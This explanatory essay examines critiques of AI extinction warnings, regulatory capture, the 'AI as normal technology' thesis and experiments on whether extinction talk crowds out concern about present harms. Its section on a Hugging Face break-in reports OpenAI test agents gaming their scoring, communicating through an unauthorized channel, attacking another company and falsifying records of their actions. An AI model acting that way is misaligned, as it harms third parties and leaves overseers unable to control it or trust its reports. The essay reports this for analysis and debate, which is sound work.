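If the critics are right about motives, a company's warning about its own model is very weak evidence that the model is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. An independent expert would give a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 33%. The company might also warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, but 80% of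 the time if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. Its warning alone should raise the estimate from 10% to only about 11%.

Given that discount, it is sensible to listen to people with nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and Bengio and Russell are known chiefly as academics. The AI Now Institute replies that the people most vocal about existential risk, including Hinton, have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That may be true, but the effect of his warnings has no bearing on whether he is right. O'Sullivan's point about research money is more relevant, because grants and influence can bias people who own no shares. It applies more to a young researcher looking for a job than to Hinton.

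Outsiders often can't check a company's warnings until later. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the large companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future ones months ahead. In May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is no longer fair to call the claims about hacking unsubstantiated. The break-in shows that a warning can be accurate even if it also advertises the company's product, though it doesn't show that AI could cause extinction.

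It is also unclear whether fear of AI benefits the companies that build it. In August 2026, when people around the United States were opposing new data centres, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was making the public hostile to AI. Amodei replied that the hostility was mostly a "crisis of trust", and that AI companies hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. SpaceX, meanwhile, courted investors with promises of abundance. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If every warning were free publicity, the company would have had no reason to do that, although it may have preferred warnings it could control.

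In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and says they are a choice. He wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer product makers, which explain the benefits, justify the costs and say they don't intend to destroy anything. He argues that companies can build very useful products from generative AI without moving towards catastrophe. This is a good argument against frightening people about a writing assistant, but OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate AI research, and a promise to cause no harm is only useful if they can keep it.

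*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a December 2025 paper, describes extinction as a "speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". Some opponents of the industry think that calling such talk advertising misses the point. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix warns that dismissing everything as hype is "dangerously inadequate" when AI is already being used against people and a jobs crisis is under way. Critics who insist that AI hardly works will also struggle to explain why it threatens anyone's job.

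Researchers could test the advertisement claim directly by describing the same product to two groups of investors or customers and warning only one group about catastrophe. If the warned group would pay more, the claim is right about its main mechanism; otherwise it is wrong. The timing of companies' warnings would be weaker evidence, since a company that warns just before selling shares might do so because it has just built a more powerful model.

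### Capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets a government to regulate in the industry's interest instead of the public's. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode accuses AI executives of trying to "scare lawmakers into passing regulation they get to write". O'Sullivan adds that if extinction is at stake, public debate seems like something society can do without, and authority passes to the few people who claim to understand the machines. The AI Now Institute thinks this shift excludes people with practical knowledge, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who object to facial recognition in classrooms.

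The same charge comes from the political right. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes a passage in which Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature". Clark found the attack "perplexing". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, also complained about an "AI safety industrial complex". Sacks is a venture capitalist (Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles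 Make It a White House Target*), so anyone who discounts arguments because of the speaker's interests would have to discount his too.

O'Sullivan and Sacks describe nearly opposite strategies. O'Sullivan thinks companies talk about extinction to keep regulation to a minimum, while Sacks thinks Anthropic does it to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Different companies may want different things, but one company's support for a new law can't confirm both accounts.

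California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic's support counts against O'Sullivan's account of the company, but the other companies' lack of support fits his account of them well.

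The law doesn't fit Sacks's account so neatly, because it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption to protect start-ups. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the rules applied to it but not to the small rivals it was supposedly trying to hurt. "We don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," Amodei said in KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

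According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions protect them. A small company that hopes to grow past the threshold, or whose product runs on a larger company's model, might still bear some of the cost. Publishing safety procedures costs a company of Anthropic's size very little, so its support for SB 53 is only modest evidence of good faith.

Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, repeated the charge in August 2026. He warned that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would hold the United States back against China. Kahn replied with Russell's quip that anyone selling sandwiches in San Francisco faces more rules than the leading AI companies do. Kahn concedes that big restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public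 is better off with food safety laws. A rule can favour large companies and still be worth having, so showing that Anthropic would gain from a law is not enough to show that the law is bad.

Researchers can look for evidence of capture without knowing a chief executive's motives. A law may include text that companies drafted, or it may impose higher costs on their rivals than on them. A company might also praise regulation in speeches but lobby against each binding bill. The capture claim would be hard to defend if companies kept supporting rules that slowed them down and spared their competitors, especially if those rules were expensive.

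Many people who warn about superintelligence want restrictions that no AI company would write for itself. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would end the main business of every leading AI laboratory. O'Sullivan replies that talk of extinction still helps the companies, because it makes routine regulation look trivial. A company can also safely praise a worldwide halt that no government is about to impose, so its position on a modest bill that might pass next month is much better evidence of what it wants.

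## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, became known for criticizing AI hype in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, but they don't think AI is a fraud or a fad. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly and remained tools. They think people who promise superintelligence and people who fear it both mistakenly treat AI as something like "a separate species".

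The thesis that AI is a normal technology has three parts: a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription is that people should keep control of AI, and that they can do so without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Someone could accept one part and reject another. For example, the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI has looked normal in the economic statistics but thinks its dangers are not normal at all.

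The word "normal" is also a frame. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it would not have told readers they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. Many readers took "normal" to mean mundane, which was not the intended meaning. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects the word from the side of AI's critics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, written from the opposite side, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence that the essay is false.

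### Why powerful technologies spread slowly

The essay distinguishes AI methods, applications and adoption. A laboratory can improve a method, such as a language model, within months. Companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to start using those products and change how they work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) splits adoption in two, which makes four stages. The table gives his examples from programming, along with the kind of evidence he matches to each stage in slides on the World Bank's website.

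| Stage | Example from programming | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at code | Benchmarks |
| Applications | Companies build coding tools from the models | Studies of how much a tool helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals use the tools to make simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | The industry reorganizes, perhaps so that each team has its own software | Economic indicators |

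Adaptation takes the longest. The first factory owners to try electricity used it to replace their steam engines but kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, which didn't work well. They took about forty years to learn to send power wherever they needed it, rebuild the factory around the assembly line, and change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan expects AI to take a couple of decades to reorganize work in the same way, and he thinks this has hardly begun even among programmers.

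Programming also shows why a much better machine may not make people much more productive. By Narayanan's estimate, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding ten times faster and nothing else changed, the whole job would go about 1.4 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5. But this limit holds only while AI is bad at the other two thirds of the work.

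Unreliability is another obstacle. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and always at the same tasks, a company can use it for those tasks. But if it could fail at any task, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan complains that the usual benchmarks give the same score in either case. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

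### Doubts about the idea of superintelligence

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They object, among other things, that people lump several achievements together. In his keynote, Narayanan distinguishes AI that builds its own successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that can do most paid work, and superintelligence, and argues that none of them implies any of the others. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii. One name for all the islands is good enough from far away, but sailors about to land need to know which island is which.

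Even "AI that builds its own successor" is vague. It could mean the kind of program researchers have had for years, which tries thousands of small changes to a model and keeps the ones that help, or a system that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world.

Narayanan also argues that the main obstacles to what people expect from superintelligence are outside the AI system. Clinical trials, for example, often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and a more intelligent computer can't make patients recover or relapse sooner. This is a serious problem for promises of quick cures, but less of a problem for the concept of superintelligence. Bostrom defined superintelligence by how well a system thinks, so a system could meet his definition while waiting ten years for trial results. The outside limits also don't apply equally to good and bad uses, since a computer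 attack doesn't have to go through trials as a drug does.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). But in a separate comparison that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best programs, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That was a statistical tie, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025, so the prediction has held so far but may not for much longer.

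Newport (2026) goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technologies spread doesn't depend on these claims, so rapid technical progress is a bigger problem for Newport's argument than for theirs.

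### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, instead of restricting who may have powerful AI. They call restriction *nonproliferation*, the word used for nuclear weapons, and argue in a May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that it would work worse for AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet limiting their spread has still taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The main techniques for building AI are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If restriction delays the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare for when it fails.

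They call a government measure *extraordinary* to the extent that it tries to prevent harms that haven't yet happened, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Court rulings and the government's own later decisions ended most of those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

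Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience comes from computer security. They write that programs that automatically search for software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, in the sense that the programs work at a scale no person can match. Anyone could download these programs for free, and defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening of orders for synthetic biology and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

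They concede a lot to Thompson. They accept that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker has no workforce to retrain. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, that restricting access to the best models might help for a short time, and that the US government is bad at the slow, cooperative work that resilience requires. The concession about government is awkward for them, since a plan that needs dozens of agencies to cooperate may be harder to carry out than one that needs a handful of companies to comply.

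Figures from 2026 show how much work there would be. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's total of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled. Repairs have also fallen behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, in a review of flaws found by Anthropic's AI, 217 were counted as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people who maintain the software.

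Resilience also can't help if humanity goes extinct, because no one would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Both points are right, so the choice between resilience and restriction depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor have deliberately not put a number on that likelihood.

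### What AI can do and how much people use it

People who expect superintelligence can point to how fast AI's methods have improved. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company described the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

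The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader picture by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best and ahead of a trend of about 14 points a year. AI is also speeding up its own development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organization that tests AI models independently, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

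Narayanan and Kapoor can cite evidence from outside the AI laboratories. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported at least some effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found no rise in profit margins at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

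If Narayanan is right about the four stages, we would expect a wide gap between what AI can do and what businesses gain from it. But people who expect an intelligence explosion can accept the same figures. They think the most important customers are the AI laboratories themselves, which don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganize before using AI to build better AI. We can't tell from a survey of ordinary employers whether they are right, but METR's estimate bears directly on the question.

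"Superhuman" is therefore accurate for a growing list of particular tasks, but not for AI in general. OpenAI's models, for example, settled a question that the best mathematicians had been unable to answer for 35 years. But Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments, and one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. AI also doesn't yet outperform people at most economically valuable work, which was the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter.

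Some of Narayanan's remarks about AI's capabilities already look dated. In July he said in a talk that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. After the autumn's proofs, mathematics looks like a very large exception. His remark that AI is much better at tasks where someone can verify the answer has held up better, because proofs can be checked.

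### The break-in at Hugging Face

Narayanan gave that keynote on July 9, 2026. The evening before, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had begun messaging each other, and by July 11 hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but it had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The Decoder had reported in July that they were trying to steal the test's answers, but METR found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. They were worried about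 a check on their methods that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. They also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and joined in anyway. (Words such as "motive" and "recognized" refer here to the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, and don't imply that they felt anything.)

METR's account has some limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI programs that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation didn't cover a later break-in at OpenAI's own systems.

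Some people see the attack as an early case of loss of control. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, calls it a "clear warning shot" in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* and predicts more serious incidents as models improve. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called it a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described it as the first cyberattack by autonomous agents and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

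Others see the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary failure of security and management. Two OpenAI employees had told executives that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report that Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that security researchers called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

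Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that investigators who focus on what the models did will build the company's defence for it. Like Sinha, they object to calling the agents "rogue". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, adds that self-serving hype about the break-in could lead regulators to the wrong remedies. Komaitis (2026) finds the escape less remarkable than what happened once the agent reached the internet. His point fits the case for resilience, since better defences elsewhere could limit the damage no matter who launched the attack.

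The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who made it famous in the 1980s. Perrow argued that when a system is complicated and its parts are tightly linked, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Good management can't entirely prevent such accidents, so this sense of "normal" is much less comforting than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

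This was at most a brief loss of control. Many of the agents stopped on July 12, when their runs ended, although METR couldn't establish why so many runs ended together. Nothing suggests that OpenAI couldn't have stopped them if it had been watching closely. But poor management explains only why nobody stopped the agents, not why they organized an attack. A badly monitored chemical tank may leak, but it doesn't look for a way out or alter its own gauges. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. More monitoring will be of limited use if the records it depends on are false.

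The break-in is also hard to reconcile with one of the central claims of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide, that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". These agents harmed another company while their developer was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, but then governments would have good reason to regulate what happens inside laboratories.

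Narayanan moved some way towards that position in a note of September 21. He doesn't mention the break-in, but he writes that human control could fail if AI built its successors entirely without people. He thinks rules about that process would be more important and more practical than rules about superintelligence or how much computing power a company uses.

### What would change each side's mind

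Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the superintelligence view into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive.

Narayanan's September note mostly addresses the first claim and whether it leads to the second. Anthropic had published figures on how much of its own work AI does. He replied that automating research tasks is not the same as automating research, and that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He argued that people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify, and that this would keep them in control. About six weeks later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably because of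 AI. That weakens part of his argument, since partial automation does seem to have sped up progress, at least where tasks are well specified.

Narayanan would have to give up much more if a company's AI built its own successors without human researchers and progress then sped up sharply. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026 he was saying that it held "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, and he gave self-improvement as an example. This retreat is reasonable, but it makes the framework less useful as a guide to the danger of self-improvement, because surveys and profits could look normal until shortly before the discontinuity. People who expect an intelligence explosion should lose confidence if companies automate nearly all their research tasks and progress still doesn't accelerate further.

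The third claim is easier to test with economic data. Hinton predicted about ten years ago that radiologists would be basically extinct within five, and there are now more of them. If AI can do most office work by 2030 but companies outside the technology industry are still no more productive, people who expect a rapid transformation will have been wrong about how quickly AI changes things outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that change to take decades, and they will have been wrong if whole industries reorganize around AI in two or three years.

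Settling the dispute over Hugging Face requires a different kind of evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to record similar incidents and investigate, ideally with independent researchers, how the models' training and working conditions led to the most serious ones. If a company monitored its agents well and gave them tasks they could complete, and they still attacked someone, it would be hard to blame management alone. If such attacks stopped once companies improved their monitoring, the case for an ordinary security failure would be much stronger. Even then, investigators would have to rule out that the agents had become better at falsifying their records.

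## Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Narayanan used to believe that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong. He also praised a new experimental study of the question, although he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. He distinguishes two versions of the worry. The first is that ordinary people who hear about extinction care less about biased software or lost jobs. The second is that groups that campaign about extinction gain influence over policy at the expense of groups that campaign about present harms. He now rejects both, but the evidence on the first is much better.

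### What crowding out would look like

*Crowding out* happens when attention to one problem reduces attention to another. To test for it, researchers have to pick people at random to read about extinction, then compare them with people who didn't read about it. An ordinary survey can't detect crowding out. If people who fear extinction worry less about biased hiring software, the reason might be their politics or their jobs rather than anything they have read.

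The figures in this table are invented. They show average concern, on a scale from 1 to 10, in a group that read no headlines and a group that read headlines about extinction. The table gives three possible results for the second group.

| Group (invented figures) | Concern about extinction | Concern about biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Extinction headlines, if they crowd out present harms | 4.6 | 6.3 |
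| Extinction headlines, if they leave present harms alone | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Extinction headlines, if worries reinforce each other | 4.6 | 7.3 |

If the experiment's headlines didn't raise concern about extinction, they were probably too weak to change anyone's mind, and steady concern about bias would tell us little about whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms.

Ratings also may not show whether the two problems compete for attention, because participants can give both a higher score. A parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. Even if concern about bias stays at 7.0, concern about extinction has risen relative to it. A stricter test would ask each participant to divide a fixed sum of money between the two problems.

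### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran the study that Narayanan praised, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). It consists of three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 that May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

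In each study, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about the harms AI does now, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't influence the answers.

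Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up two things, so in Study 2 participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Study 3 included all three questions.

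The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer. The last column gives the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

| Question | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
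|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
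| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, so they were strong enough to have some effect. Of the seven results about immediate harm, six were increases, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. The seventh was a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact. The fall is consistent with talk of extinction crowding out concern about present harms, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

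Study 3 asked the same question of more people and found a slight rise. Differences between the studies might matter: half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. Study 3 alone makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely on any of the three questions, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. So if talk of extinction does reduce concern about present harms in this way, the effect is probably small.

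Hoes and Gilardi state without qualification in their title and introduction that talk of existential risk does not distract from present harms. At the end of their results, they report more cautiously that they found no "consistent evidence" that it does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The word "automatically" is warranted because the experiments don't rule out this effect in other conditions.

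Gilardi also says there that people are "much more worried" about present risks. Participants did think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them, which isn't surprising because those harms are already happening. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were picturing the death of everyone on Earth. Many may have had something vaguer in mind.

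### What five headlines cannot show

Participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. People who follow the news have been reading about extinction on and off since 2023, and years of exposure might reduce their interest in other subjects, or in extinction itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how to rally the public behind AI governance, argues that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. If so, those messages probably haven't drawn many people away from other causes either.

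*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how urgently the world should prevent one. An evening of discussion is much longer exposure than five headlines, but the survey was about existential risk, so it doesn't show whether the audience left caring less about bias.

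*The next media fueled moral technology panic* has a more promising design. It surveys the same people several times and links their answers to the news coverage of ChatGPT they could have read. Researchers could use this design to study concern about extinction and present harms, but it would be harder to tell cause from effect because people choose their own newspapers.

The control group is another limitation. Its members read nothing, so the experiments compare reading about extinction with not reading about AI at all, whereas editors choose between stories. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about a biased benefits system, readers may never learn that the system exists, even if they care about bias as much as before.

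Most importantly, the participants were ordinary citizens reporting their own opinions. But O'Sullivan and other critics who say talk of extinction diverts attention are mostly thinking of legislators, editors and funders, who have to choose between competing demands.

### What newspapers covered

*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that, before chatbots, reporters wrote far more about AI's productivity and efficiency than about ethics or regulation. Positive business news was therefore competing with stories about present harms long before talk of extinction was.

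*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch, taken from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The number of articles about AI rose from 132 a month to 842. The share with at least some language of danger or risk rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of articles with such language went from about 50 a month to nearly 380.

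Ryazanov and his co-authors then read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was presented as the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses, such as fraud. Vague or unspecified threats, the category nearest to talk of extinction, also roughly doubled their share, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

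Concrete harms and vague threats therefore both got more coverage. Attention to AI was growing so fast that coverage of one subject could increase without reducing coverage of another. But the sample ends on May 31, 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all of the coverage that followed. The sample may also exaggerate the growth, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages.

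In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects by the kind of risk they mentioned. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. Risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, legal problems and violations of rights in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.2%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13%.

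Extinction plainly didn't dominate the news. But we can't tell from these percentages whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of other subjects, because they combine the months before and after the warnings of 2023. The percentages are also rough. Allaham and his co-authors could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls. They sorted the articles with GPT-4o, which put about 15% of 1,060 human-labelled test examples in a plainly wrong category.

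Environmental damage is the harm that newspapers most plausibly neglected. It appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental damage less often (0.7% against 2.4%). This pattern would fit existential risk drawing attention away from environmental damage, but right-leaning newspapers probably had other reasons for ignoring carbon emissions.

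Estimates of how much news coverage discusses extinction depend on how the articles are categorized. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries, this time with a scheme that has no separate category for extinction. The scheme includes it under "AI safety, failures and limitations", which a fifth of the American articles mentioned. Within that category, left-leaning outlets covered subjects such as ChatGPT's weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets covered the possible end of humanity. Counting the whole category as talk of extinction would therefore greatly overestimate how much there was.

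### Research, money and official time

Swoboda and colleagues found the diversion argument largely unsupported. They rely on a 2023 analysis of Google searches, grants and policy, which they take to show that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that foundations were still funding work on it.

The analysis estimated how searches for various topics changed when more people searched for existential risk, after accounting for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about copyright fell somewhat, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by a similar amount. The method assumes that nothing else influenced both sets of searches, which is acknowledged in the analysis to be untrue. In spring 2023, almost everything to do with AI was in the news at once.

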